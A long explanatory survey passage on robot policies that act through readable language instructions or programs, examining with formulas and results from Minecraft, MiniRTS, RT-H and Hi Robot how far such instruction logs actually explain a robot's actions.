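# Robot policies that act through human language or code, and how far this makes them readable

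## What makes a robot policy readable by construction

A robot policy is the rule, usually a learned one, by which a robot turns what it observes into actions. In most recent systems the rule is a large neural network, and nobody can tell from its internal numbers why the arm moved left. Some policies instead first choose a short instruction in human language, or call a named function in a program, and a second component carries it out. Anyone who can read the instruction or function name then has a record of what the robot chose, without any extra tool, though it is harder to determine how much that record explains.

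When a household robot is asked to clear a table, its observation is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment, and its actions are commands to its joints or gripper. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that tidies kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. The model's observation combines the images from all the cameras with the robot's configuration, such as its joint angles and the pose of its gripper. The later *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes fifty commands at a time, which is one second of movement on most of its robots. A policy that goes straight from images to commands leaves behind a long list of joint positions, whereas one with a readable middle step first issues an instruction such as "pick up the cup", which stays in the log.

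Engineers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward defined by the task's designer, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward for clearing a table might be a single point when the table is empty, defined without reference to cups or words. In behaviour cloning, people record demonstrations of the task done well, and training adjusts the policy until it gives the recorded actions a high probability. Behaviour cloning is the usual way to make a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Its builders typically start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on robot demonstrations.

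### Explaining a policy afterwards, or reading the policy itself

*TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining trained agents, distinguishes intrinsic methods, which restrict the policy itself to structures that people can follow, such as decision trees and programs, from post-hoc methods, which explain a policy after it has been built. Post-hoc methods are the usual way to explain an opaque policy. For example, one could train a network to clear tables and then fit a small, separate decision tree that imitates it. The tree is easy to follow, but the network still moves the arm, so the tree explains a movement only as far as it imitates the network accurately.

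Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning class both hierarchical policies (those with an upper level that directs a lower one) and programs as intrinsic, though the fit is imperfect. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, also sorted methods by whether they explain a policy's whole behaviour (global) or a single decision (local). They classed a policy written as a program as intrinsic and global, and a hierarchy that works through human instructions as intrinsic and local. This seems right, because the text of a program covers situations that have not come up yet, while an instruction such as "pick up the cup" covers only the present one.

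*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and lists 54 works whose policies are understandable by their form. Hierarchical policies are the largest group, with 20 works, and programs the smallest, with three. Only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works focus on interpretability, and Saulières notes that researchers originally introduced hierarchy to improve performance and generalisation. Readability was often a by-product, which is a reason to check it before relying on it.

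The two surveys disagree about a well-known method that Verma and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searches for a short program that drives as much like the network as possible. Puiutta and Veith count the program as intrinsic, while Saulières classes it as a surrogate model, an understandable stand-in for an opaque policy. This disagreement matters less than whether the program or the network drives the car. If the program drives, its text is the policy, however it was produced, but if the network drives, the program only describes the network and may be wrong about it.

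### The instructor and the executor

The same question of what is really steering arises inside a two-level policy. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, give the standard form. An instructor I receives the observation o and draws a message m, a string of natural language. An executor E receives the message together with the observation and draws an action a. Researchers call the pair a latent language policy. Adding up over all the messages the instructor might have sent gives the probability of an action:

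π(a | o) = Σₘ I(m | o) · E(a | m, o)

Suppose a cup and a plate are on the table. The instructor sends "pick up the cup" with probability 0.7 and "pick up the plate" with probability 0.3. An executor that mostly follows the message reaches for the cup with probability 0.9 after the first message and 0.1 after the second. Overall, the robot reaches for the cup with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

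If the executor instead reaches for the cup with probability 0.66 whatever the message is, the total is again 0.66. In general, if E(a | m, o) is the same for every m, it factors out of the sum, and because the instructor's probabilities add up to one, π(a | o) = E(a | o). The instructor still writes sensible English to the log, but it has no effect on what the robot does.

In this example a careful reader of the log would notice something wrong, because the robot would often reach for the cup after "pick up the plate". The problem is harder to detect when the instructions and movements match. Suppose the instructor always names the object nearest the edge, and the executor, having learned from the same recordings, always grabs that object. Words and movements then agree on every table because both follow from the same image, and deleting the instructor would not change any movement. Ordinary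 logging would not reveal this, but it could be detected by giving the executor a counterfactual instruction, which is a different but feasible instruction in the same scene.

The loophole exists because the executor has its own view of the scene. Jacob and colleagues also analyse a toy game in which the executor sees only a message. Another player sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, and the executor then presses a red or a blue button. Everything the executor knows about the shape must therefore come from the message. A robot's executor cannot work this way because it needs the camera to find the cup.

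So an executor can ignore its instructions. Does training push it to? With the usual kind of data, quite possibly. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put a bound on how much demonstrations can teach a policy about words. Write H for uncertainty, measured as entropy. The information that message and action share, once the observation is known, is

H(m | o) − H(m | a, o) ≤ H(m | o)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene. If every recording of a cluttered table is labelled "clear the table", that uncertainty is zero, and a model can't learn from these recordings what the words add to the image. It may still have some sensitivity to words from earlier training on other data. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) add in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that each demonstration supplies a long series of images and actions but only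 one sentence, which makes a model prone to predicting actions from vision alone.

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA with the instructions masked and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. On the part of the benchmark that varies the objects, the masked model succeeded 99.6% of the time, against 98.8% for the normal model. On the part where one scene goes with several possible tasks, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, against 97.4%. This is good evidence that many test scenes can be solved without language, so a high success rate on the first kind of scene gives almost no evidence of whether the instructions matter. The result is weaker evidence that a model trained with instructions ignores them, because the masked model never had the chance to use them.

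The executor may also have other ways to bypass the message. Black and colleagues remove one of them. In their model, the upper step turns the overall task, such as "put away the dishes", into a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the action then depends on the subtask and the observation but not directly on the overall task. *RT-H* (2024) splits the work similarly, with messages like "move arm forward", but its lower level also receives the overall task, so a robot could in principle work out what to do next from the task and the image and ignore the message. The executor in the model of Ai and colleagues receives the task, the subtask, labels for speed and quality, and sometimes a generated picture of how the scene should look in a few seconds. Training randomly drops parts of this input, including the subtask text, so that the model also works without them. This is useful engineering,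 but it means the sentence in the log is only one of several influences on the action.

### Three conditions

A readable choice explains what the robot does only if three things are true of it.

1. **The words lie on the path that produces the action.** If one changes the message and keeps the scene, the movement should change. Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, argued that their block-stacking agent in Minecraft meets this by design, because it can reach its earlier skills only through verbal descriptions, though the same agent also has a branch that picks movements directly, with no instruction in between.
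2. **The robot carries the words out in their ordinary meaning.** An executor could depend completely on the message and still treat "pick up the cup" as its signal for fetching the plate. A reward for an empty table would be just as high. Jacob and colleagues call a slide into such private usage semantic drift.
3. **A person can use them.** Somebody who reads the message should be able to do something better than before, such as predicting the next movement or stepping in before a mistake.

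A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another. The robot that grabs whatever is nearest the edge fails the test of the path, even though its log accurately describes what it does in plain English. The robot with a private code passes that test, but its log misleads everyone who reads it.

Usefulness to a person is the easiest of the three to take for granted, because an English sentence already looks like an explanation. Puiutta and Veith define interpretability by this usefulness, saying that the information should ultimately enable non-experts to predict what the model will do. Yet only five of the 13 methods they selected had been evaluated for whether non-experts were satisfied with them or found them useful.

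### What an instruction can answer

Even if all three conditions hold, a reader can learn from "pick up the cup" only what the robot is attempting now. How precisely they learn this depends on how much movement a single message covers. In the hierarchical system from *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a command holds for five steps before the upper level issues another. A single message can cover much more movement in *Pixel* (2026), a household robot whose upper level picks from a fixed list of skills. One skill, "Clean table", stands for the fixed instruction "Pick up the handheld vacuum and clean the dining table," and covers everything from grasping the vacuum to the last stroke. A person who took "Clean table" to mean that the robot would carry the cups away would be wrong, and could find out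 only by looking up the full instruction.

The message mostly leaves out how the robot will make the movement. Ai and colleagues give the example of "open the fridge door", which does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle. They add generated pictures partly to supply such missing details. Chen and colleagues train their executor on finer commands, including "move left and close the gripper" and commands that name pixel positions in the camera image. These come closer to describing the movement, but someone who reads only "move left" does not learn what the movement is for.

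The message also doesn't give a reason. The robot may have chosen the cup because it was nearest, because it was about to fall, or because most of the demonstrations began with cups, and the sentence would be the same in each case. The choice came from I(m | o), usually a neural network as opaque as any other. The command may also have little room for a reason. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a language model sends subtasks to the π0.5 model, and its commands must be short and concrete, such as "pick up the red cup", because extra descriptors or hedges make the robot perform worse. Commands worded to suit the executor can therefore be too bare for a person reading the log.

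A log of a robot's instructions covers only part of what people want to know. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 participants videos and written reports of robots doing housework and collected 1,893 questions they would ask the robot. The largest category, at 21.4%, was about details of the execution. It included 128 questions about whether the robot had done a particular thing, which can often be checked in the log, and 54 about how exactly it had done the task, which usually can't. About as many questions in total were about why the robot did something (9.8%), how it knew something (6.4%) and how it decided (5.4%), and a bare instruction doesn't contain the answer to any of these.

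The participants also rated how important each question was, and why-questions came second from the bottom. A lack of reasons may therefore be a smaller problem for household users than the research literature's interest in them would suggest. Participants gave the highest ratings to questions about what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure it is acting correctly. "Pick up the cup" doesn't specify what the robot will do if the cup slips, but a program might, if it has a branch for a failed grasp.

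Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model answering such questions without access to the robot's records may make up the answers. With a log of instructions, the model doesn't have to make up an answer to "what were you doing?", provided that the instructions actually drove the movements. But it would still have to guess the answer to "why the cup first?" if it had only that log.

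## Policies that choose from a fixed set of human instructions

The simplest way to make an instructor's messages readable is to have it choose each one from a list that people wrote in advance. This section examines three agents that work this way: one stacks blocks in Minecraft, one pushes objects around in a physics simulation, and one plays a strategy game. None of them controlled a physical robot, but they are small enough for a reader to see exactly where the agent uses words and where it works without them.

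### Reaching old skills through two-word instructions

Shu and colleagues built the Minecraft agent. It starts in one of two rooms, along with some coloured blocks, and sees the room only from its own position. Its eight raw actions are moving in four directions, turning left or right, "pick up" and "put down". Each of its 24 tasks is a two-word instruction that combines one of four skills with one of six colours. "Find blue" means walking up to a blue block, "Get blue" means picking one up, "Put blue" means putting one down, and "Stack blue" means stacking two of them.

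The agent learns in four stages, one skill at a time. The first policy, π₀, can only find blocks, and it is an ordinary network that maps an image and an instruction directly to a raw action. π₁ adds the ability to get blocks, π₂ to put them down, and π₃ to stack them. Each policy from π₁ onwards contains the previous one and can use it only by sending it an instruction.

At stage k the agent has a task g and observes a state s. Its policy has four parts:

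- The base policy, πₖ₋₁, is everything the agent had learned by the previous stage. It takes an old instruction g′ and carries it out.
- The instruction policy chooses g′. It draws the skill word and the colour word separately, so the probability of "Find blue" is the probability of "Find" times the probability of "blue".
- The augmented flat policy ignores the old skills and goes from the state and the task straight to a raw action. The agent needs it because no combination of finding and getting will put a block down.
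- The switch policy draws a number e, which is 0 if the base policy is to act and 1 if the flat policy is.

Shu and colleagues combine the parts in one equation:

πₖ(a | s, g) = πₖ₋₁(a | s, g′)^(1−e) · π_aug(a | s, g)^e

A factor raised to the power zero is one, so the exponents select which policy acts. The base policy acts on g′ if e = 0, and the flat policy acts if e = 1.

It helps to average over the random choices of e and g′. For a single decision, this gives

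π_sw(0 | s, g) · Σ π_inst(g′ | s, g) · πₖ₋₁(a | s, g′) + π_sw(1 | s, g) · π_aug(a | s, g)

where the sum runs over all old instructions. The sum is the usual formula for a latent language policy, with the instruction policy as instructor and the base policy as executor. The last term is a way around the words. If the switch picks the flat branch with probability 0.2, then a fifth of the decisions in that state have no instruction behind them, however clear the other four fifths are.

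The agent draws an instruction at every step, even when e = 1 and the base policy never receives it. A log of all the instructions drawn would therefore include some that had no effect, so the log also has to record the switch.

### A prior over what comes next

Some orders of instructions make no sense, such as putting a block down before getting it. To save the agent from rediscovering this, Shu and colleagues add a "stochastic temporal grammar". For each task, it lists the probability that one choice follows another. These probabilities start out uniform, and after every successful episode the training procedure re-estimates them from the sequences of choices that have led to success.

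The agent then multiplies the network's preferences by the table's. After the first step, the rule for instructions is

π′_inst(g′ₜ) ∝ π_inst(g′ₜ | sₜ, g) · ρ(eₜ = 0, g′ₜ | eₜ₋₁, g′ₜ₋₁, g)

where ρ is the table's probability of this choice given the previous one. A separate set of probabilities covers the opening step. The grammar reweights the switch in the same way but leaves the choice of raw actions alone.

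Suppose the task is "Stack blue", the agent has just finished "Get blue", and the network gives "Find blue" and "Put blue" a probability of 0.5 each. If "Find blue" came next in 60% of past successes and "Put blue" in 10%, multiplying these frequencies by the network's probabilities gives 0.30 and 0.05. After rescaling, "Find blue" has a probability of 0.86. The picture of the room favoured neither instruction, so the difference comes entirely from past successes. A sensible sequence in the log may therefore come partly from what worked before rather than from what the agent sees now, and a reader can't tell the two apart from the log.

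### How the agent learns to use the words

The agent receives +1 for completing the task and −0.5 for issuing an instruction that is impossible in the current game, such as one to find a block that isn't there. Either event ends the episode. There are no other rewards, so only the penalty directly discourages the agent from choosing instructions that don't fit the scene.

Each stage after the first has two phases. At first the agent practises only old tasks, which teaches the new instruction policy how to call on the base policy. Once its average reward on those tasks passes 0.9, it also gets the new tasks and has to learn when its old skills are enough. Training all the parts at once proved unstable, so Shu and colleagues update the switch, the instruction policy and the flat policy in turn, for 500 iterations each. Their update rule has no term for the base policy, so "Find blue" still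 makes the agent do what it did at the earlier stage, which is a safeguard for anyone relying on the words.

### The log for "Stack blue"

Shu and colleagues illustrate the result with the task "Stack blue". π₃ breaks it into "Get blue", "Find blue" and "Put blue", and lower levels break some of these up further. In Salesforce's *Thinking out Loud*, a post from the lab behind the work, the explanation is that the agent picks up one blue block, locates a second one, and places the first on the second. Written out with the switch's choices, the log looks like this:

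- "Stack blue": the task
  - "Get blue": instruction
    - "Find blue": instruction, followed by π₀'s raw movements
    - turn left: raw action from the flat branch, with no instruction of its own
  - "Find blue": instruction, followed by π₀'s raw movements
  - "Put blue": instruction
    - put down: raw action from the flat branch, with no instruction of its own

Of the two flat steps, "Put down" under "Put blue" is easy to understand, but "Turn left" under "Get blue" isn't, because the agent has already found the block and nothing explains why it should turn. The published walk-through also stops there, although "Get blue" means picking the block up and "pick up" is one of the raw actions. A complete log would presumably include "pick up" too, again from the flat branch.

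The raw movements under "Find blue" have no words between them either, because π₀ is a plain network.

Another problem is that "Find blue" appears twice and refers to a different block each time. The agent can name only a skill and a colour, so it cannot specify "the other blue block". Two consecutive lines of "Find blue" can also mean that the first attempt failed. The agent lets each base policy run to its end before choosing again, and Salesforce notes that the higher level learns to repeat a subtask that the lower one did not complete in the allotted time. Here the position of "Get blue" gives the reader a clue to which meaning applies, but the wording is identical in both cases.

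### Did the instructions help?

Shu and colleagues compared the agent with a flat policy that started from the same π₀ and had no instructions in between. They trained both in the two small rooms, then removed the wall between the rooms and tested both in the larger space. The success rates were:

| Task | Small rooms, with instructions | Small rooms, flat | Big room, with instructions | Big room, flat |
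|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 98.0% | 72.3% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 96.5% | 64.8% | 45.0% |
| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | no result | 61.3% | no result |

The flat policy has no result for stacking because it still had not learned the full set of tasks adequately after four days of training. On the easier tasks in familiar rooms, the two policies perform almost equally well. The hierarchical policy does better in the big room, which Shu and colleagues attribute mainly to its upper level calling the same skill repeatedly until it works. This benefit comes from having levels, and would probably appear with numbered skills as well as named ones.

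In another experiment, Shu and colleagues trained both policies to get a block when it was the only one in the room, then tested them with other blocks present. The flat policy's success rate fell to 29%, while the agent with instructions succeeded 94% of the time. Neither policy had needed to pay attention to colour during training, but the agent with instructions could still call on a base policy that responded differently to "Find blue" and "Find red", so it went to the right block. This is fairly good evidence that the instruction affects the action. Changing the instruction and checking whether the action changes would show this more directly, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

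The claim that people can follow the agent rests on a set of example plans. In one, the agent skips "Find" because it is already standing in front of the block, which suggests that it isn't following a fixed script. But nobody asked readers to predict anything from these plans, and the agent is not among the five in Puiutta and Veith's survey whose evaluations involved users.

### Training the executor first

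Shu and colleagues protect the old skills by leaving them out of later updates. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019) separates the instructor and executor completely. The executor finishes training before the instructor starts, and language is the only interface between them.

The simulated world contains up to five objects, and the agent is a point that can jump anywhere and push an object in one of eight directions. An instruction describes an arrangement of objects, often as a question, such as whether there is a rubber cyan ball behind the green sphere. The agent fulfils it by making the answer yes. A small program checks the objects' positions and returns 1 if the description is true and 0 if it isn't. The executor is rewarded when a push changes the result from 0 to 1.

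Early in training, hardly any pushes carry out their instructions, so the executor has little to learn from. Jiang and colleagues address this by relabelling. If a push fails at its instruction but happens to put the cyan ball behind the green sphere, the training procedure stores it again as a success at the instruction describing that result. Without relabelling, the executor performed much worse. The same program determines which descriptions have become true, so every sentence gets its meaning from a rule that people can read and run.

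Jiang and colleagues started from 600 instructions and expanded them with synonyms and paraphrases to more than 10,000. They then measured how many instructions the executor could fulfil in an episode of 100 steps. When they held back a random 30% of the 600 instructions from training, the executor averaged 21.5 on both the training instructions and the held-out ones. In a harder test, no training instruction had the word "red" in its first half and every test instruction did. The executor then averaged 20.1 on the training instructions and 8.1 on the test ones. An executor that received the same information as a code without word structure averaged 7.5 and 0.8.

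So the executor has learned something about the word "red" that carries over to sentences it has never seen, but it keeps well under half of its competence on those sentences. Two equally clear instructions in a log may therefore differ greatly in how reliably the agent carries them out. That reliability depends on what the executor has practised, which a reader can't tell from the words.

With the executor fixed, the instructor learns to pick from a list of 80 instructions, or 240 in a version with more varied objects. The executor follows each instruction for five steps before the instructor chooses again. The instructor's reward depends on the whole final arrangement, which in one task must satisfy ten conditions at once. The full agent used the same executor for three such tasks and solved all of them. A flat agent trained with a standard method solved two. Two other hierarchical methods,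 which used subgoals or sub-policies without language, learned none. When the agents worked from camera images, the flat agent made no progress, while the full agent again solved all three tasks.

Those comparisons somewhat overstate the advantage of using language, because the list already contains the relations between objects that matter for the tasks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the agent substantial structure. The flat agent had to discover that structure from a reward it almost never received. In the version with more varied objects, the instructor also needed the objects' true positions and properties, because it had trouble learning from images.

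Because the instructor and executor are trained separately, the instructor cannot change what a sentence makes the executor do. But its reward depends only on the final arrangement, so it could learn to send "put the red ball to the right of the purple one" because the resulting push also tends to move the green ball into place. Someone reading the log would then know what the executor was attempting but get the wrong idea of why.

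Other designs train the level that picks instructions together with the level that carries them out. *Select-to-Act* (Zhang, Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes an agent for the game RTFM (Read to Fight Monsters), which comes with written tips on how to win. A selector scores each tip against the current state and picks one, and an executor acts on it for a fixed number of steps. To keep the behaviour consistent with the tip, the selector earns an extra reward when the numerical representation of the tip resembles the average representation of the states that followed. But training keeps adjusting the networks that produce both representations, so the tip can lose its ordinary meaning (semantic drift) even when the match is close.

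### Picking from five hundred human orders

The lists so far came from the agents' designers. *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) instead took its list from instructions people typed while playing a version of MiniRTS, a simple real-time strategy game. Players send peasants to mine, construct buildings, train units such as archers and dragons, and try to defeat an opponent they can only partly see.

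To collect data, Hu and colleagues had people play in pairs. One person, the instructor, typed instructions but could not move anything. The other, the executor, controlled the units and was supposed to follow the instructions rather than try to win. The instructor could warn an executor who strayed from them. The pairs played 5,392 games and produced 76,045 instructions, of which 50,669 were unique. Instructions averaged nine or ten words, and each led to roughly seven low-level actions.

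Players can reasonably try many strategies from the same position, so the next instruction is hard to predict from the position alone. A model can therefore learn from these games what information the instructions add to the position.

Hu and colleagues trained both levels by behaviour cloning, with no reward for winning. The instructor first decides whether to issue a new instruction. If so, it scores each instruction on its list by comparing a vector for the instruction with a vector for the state of the game, then turns the scores into probabilities. In the best version, the list holds the 500 instructions people used most often. The executor then chooses an action for every unit.

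The executor uses the last five instructions rather than only the latest, because an order like "keep scouting" still applies after the next one arrives. It also weights the five differently for each unit. When Hu and colleagues restricted it to the current instruction, its win rate fell from 57.9% to 52.9%. To find out why a particular archer moved, a reader of the log would have to consider five lines without knowing which of them mattered for that archer.

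A model that imitated human actions without seeing instructions had an average loss of 3.15, compared with 2.88 for a model that saw them (lower means better prediction). The difference, 0.27, is a rough measure of the information that instructions and actions share once the state of the game is known. It is clearly above zero, so the executor does use the words. But it is small next to the remaining 2.88, which fits the fact that "attack" doesn't specify which unit should go where.

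The effect on play was larger. Against an opponent that imitated human actions without instructions, the full agent won 57.9% of games, lost 30.5% and drew the rest. That opponent won about 41% of games against itself. Human pairs won 58.6% of their games, but they played scripted opponents, so their win rate is not comparable with the agent's.

Hu and colleagues also watched the agent play and found that most instructions were plausible and were carried out plausibly. But they report that the executor sometimes acted without an instruction, partly because the human players had done so, and that the instructor sometimes gave impossible orders, such as attacking with a unit it didn't have. Imitation training has no penalty like the Minecraft agent's for instructions that don't fit the scene.

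### What a list buys and what it costs

A fixed list guarantees that every message is well formed. It also makes it possible to test every message. Engineers could give each of the 24, 80 or 500 instructions to the executor in many scenes and record how often it does what the words mean. Jiang and colleagues already have a program that would score the results. Nobody can do this for every sentence that a large language model might write. The list guarantees only the form of a message, though. Jacob and colleagues, who reused the list of 500, note that it rules out garbled strings and so lets them concentrate on semantic drift, which they then found.

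A policy that chooses from a fixed set of instructions cannot express anything the set has no phrase for. The frequencies that Hu and colleagues list for the 100 most common instructions add up to about 13% of everything people typed. The hundredth instruction occurred 41 times, so each of the next 400 occurred at most 41 times. The full list of 500 therefore covers at most about a third of the instructions people gave.

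Much of the missing two thirds differs only in wording. "Build a dragon", "Make a dragon", "Create a dragon", "Build dragon" and "Make dragon" are all among the top 100, so the list has far fewer than 500 distinct meanings, and the people in the study expressed fewer than 50,669. But some of the missing instructions differ in meaning. A random sample of the human instructions includes "If attacked retreat south", "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and an order to build a town hall between two particular mineral patches. The top 100 contain no conditions, exceptions or directions. They do contain "Kill him", which is ordinary English but doesn't help a reader who can't see who "him" is.

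The agent also plays worse when the list is short. It won 47.8% of its games with 50 instructions to choose from, 55.4% with 250, and 57.9% with 500. The gain depends on treating the instructions as language. When the instructor handled each one as an unrelated symbol, its win rate rose from 44.6% to 49.7% and then fell to 43.1%, presumably because it saw too few examples of each. Using the words lets it apply what it learns about "build 2 archers" to "build 3 archers".

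When the Minecraft agent has no phrase for what it needs to do, it falls back on its flat branch and acts without words. This happens most when it is learning a new skill, just when an observer would most like an explanation, and the skill gets a name only at the next stage. An agent without such a branch has to send the closest phrase it has. It can approximate "If attacked retreat south" by sending "Retreat" at the right moment, but the reader then learns of the plan only after the attack has begun.

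The instructor could instead compose its own sentences, but that was hard in 2019. In a preliminary experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained a generator to turn ten numbers into an instruction and let the instructor choose the numbers. This performed about as well as a fixed list, and the generator tended to omit some kinds of sentence. Hu and colleagues trained a model that can write word by word, but it won 54.8% of its games, less than the version that picks from a fixed list. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Hierarchical Decision Making* (2019) pointed out that even that model only ranked instructions from the training data and never wrote new ones. Another reviewer asked why the agent should use text at all, since a program would also be readable and easier to interpret correctly.

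*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes later systems, such as Hi Robot, that need no list because a vision-language model writes the steps. The instructor can then write any step, but the executor may still be unable to follow it. Chen and colleagues give an example from robot manipulation in which the instructor correctly worked out that the robot should pick up a screw. Each time it sent "grasp the screw", the executor failed to recognise the screw and grasped some other object. Chen and colleagues think "move up and left" would probably have worked, but an interface restricted to the names of subtasks does not allow that instruction.

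## Large models that instruct a robot in open-ended language

Researchers first used large language models to choose from a robot's list of skills, and later to instruct robots without such a list. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, takes the first approach. A user asks for something that takes many steps, such as "bring me a cold drink", and a language model breaks it into tasks like opening the fridge and picking up a Coke can. Each task must match a skill the robot already has. The language model may rank a sensible step highly even when the robot can't carry it out at that moment, so SayCan adjusts the choice with an affordance function, which estimates whether a skill would work in the current situation.

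SayCan's language model had only a text description of the scene. *RT-H* argues that such a model can't determine what "left" means for the robot or when to close the gripper. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "that's not trash", which is impossible to interpret without seeing what the robot is holding. A vision-language model takes in images along with text, so it can write an instruction that fits what the camera shows. RT-H and Hi Robot both use such models, but their instructions differ in how closely they specify the robot's movements.

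### Movement phrases in RT-H

RT-H, from Google DeepMind and Stanford, uses a single vision-language model with 55 billion parameters as both instructor and executor. The model answers two questions. The first gives it the camera image and the task, such as "close the pistachio jar", and asks which skill the robot needs now. The model answers with a phrase such as "move arm forward" or "rotate arm right", which serves as the instructor's message. The second question adds this phrase to the image and task, and asks for an action. The model answers with numbers for how far to move and turn the gripper, whether to open or close it, and whether to stop.

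Asking both questions one after the other at every step would double the computing time, so the team trained the model to predict each phrase one step ahead. At each step, the model computes an action using the phrase it predicted at the previous step, while also predicting the phrase for the next step. A reader of the log therefore has to match each action with the phrase that the model chose from the previous image. If a cup topples between two images, the robot takes one more step using the phrase chosen before the cup fell.

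A program generated the training phrases because people had proved unreliable at labelling movements. They often misplaced the point where one skill ended and the next began, or misjudged directions because of the camera angle. The program reads the robot's record of its own motion, turns each component into a direction, drops the small ones and lists the rest from largest to smallest. A robot that is mostly moving forward while starting to close its gripper gets the label "move arm forward and close gripper". Combining directions produced more than 2,500 phrases, of which roughly 250 were in active use.

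This gives every phrase a public definition, but the definition specifies little more than the main direction. In demonstrations labelled "move arm forward", the forward movement averages 7.7 units with a standard deviation of 6.2, and the arm also turns by varying amounts. The robot needs this freedom because the same phrase requires different movements in different scenes, such as tilting the arm to grasp a napkin or angling it downward to avoid a cereal dispenser. The team also tried writing a fixed routine for each phrase, but for many phrases no single routine was both safe and efficient.

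The team trained RT-H on 100,000 demonstrations and tested it ten times on each of eight difficult kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 25% for RT-2, which has the same architecture but goes straight from image and task to action. With 80 trials per method, the gap is about twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Much of the improvement seems to come from having a good intermediate step, whether or not people can read it. When the team replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, performance fell sharply. But when they grouped similar actions automatically and numbered the groups, the robot did only slightly worse than with phrases, and it did better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing the jar.

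### Whole subtasks in Hi Robot

Hi Robot, from the company Physical Intelligence, issues commands such as "pick up one piece of lettuce". Its instructor receives the camera images and the user's request, which can be as complex as asking for a vegetarian sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. The executor, a VLA called π0, computes a short series of movements from the images, the command, and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers. The instructor and executor are separate models trained from the same three-billion-parameter vision-language model. The instructor writes a new command every second, or immediately when the user speaks, and the executor runs more often.

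The instructor can also generate replies to the user, such as "Sure, I won't put cheese on it" for someone who is lactose intolerant, which the system plays through a speaker. The reply and the command come from the same model and will often agree, but the system deletes the reply before passing the command to the executor, so the reply doesn't affect the robot's movement.

To train the instructor, Shi and colleagues needed examples of complicated requests paired with suitable commands, which ordinary robot demonstrations don't contain. They cut demonstrations into skills lasting one to three seconds and labelled each one. They then showed a large vision-language model the scene, the earlier steps and a label such as "pick up the lettuce", and asked what a user might have said to prompt that step. The model might suggest "Can you add some lettuce for me?" The instructor then learned to produce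 the label from the scene and the invented request.

Every command the instructor learns this way describes something a robot has done in a demonstration. The executor should therefore fail to recognise fewer sensible commands, although Shi and colleagues note that the instructor and executor have no other information about each other's abilities. But the person who controlled the robot in the recording never heard the requests, so the instructor learns plausible links between requests and actions rather than anyone's actual reasons.

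Shi and colleagues tested Hi Robot on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method. An evaluator who didn't know which method was running judged whether each command fitted the request and the scene. Hi Robot scored more than 40% higher on this measure than OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model that sent commands to the same executor. GPT-4o's commands included "pick up bermuda triangle", and it sometimes called every object a plate or a spoon.

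In another test, an expert typed the commands, and the executor worked almost flawlessly. This suggests that most failures came from choosing the wrong command, which readers can see in a log, and that the commands really do steer the robot. The accuracy score can't show the second point, because it compares the command with the request and doesn't check whether the movement matched the command.

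### What each log lets a reader see

Suppose a user asks a robot to throw away the trash but leave the dishes, and a paper cup is next to a bowl. The invented log below shows what the two kinds of message might look like, simplified to one line per second.

| Time | Command, as in Hi Robot | Phrase, as in RT-H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | pick up the paper cup | move arm forward |
| 1 s | pick up the paper cup | move arm down and forward |
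| 2 s | pick up the paper cup | close gripper |
| 3 s | put the paper cup in the trash | move arm up |
| 4 s | put the paper cup in the trash | move arm left |
| 5 s | put the paper cup in the trash | open gripper |

If the instructor mistakes the bowl for trash, its first command will be "pick up the bowl", and an observer has about two seconds to stop the robot before it touches anything. The phrases might be exactly the same as for the cup, since the bowl is right next to it. If the gripper instead closes too early and misses the cup, the phrase "close gripper" appears at the wrong moment, but the command is still "pick up the paper cup", as it would be if everything were going well.

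Neither log contains the user's restriction, "Leave the dishes." Each log just contains no commands about the bowl, and it would look the same if the instructor had never detected the bowl.

RT-H describes a trade-off in how detailed the phrases should be. Finer phrases give the executor more guidance but are harder for the instructor to predict. Some phrases are also easier to label than others. A program can compute "move arm forward" from the robot's own records, while "grasp the object handle" would probably require human labelling or reliable object detection. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't settle which level of detail is most useful to a reader. I expect the object's name to matter more than the arm's direction to someone supervising a household robot, while an engineer debugging a failed grasp might want the reverse.

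A log can also mix the two levels. Hi Robot's training data includes small corrective movements such as "move the right arm to the left", which Shi and colleagues extracted automatically from the robot's actions.

### Whether the executor also knows the task

RT-H and Hi Robot differ in another way that matters more for whether the log can be trusted. If g is the user's request, the formula for a latent language policy becomes, for RT-H,

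π(a | o, g) = Σₘ I(m | o, g) · E(a | m, o, g)

and for Hi Robot,

π(a | o, g) = Σₘ I(m | o, g) · E(a | m, o)

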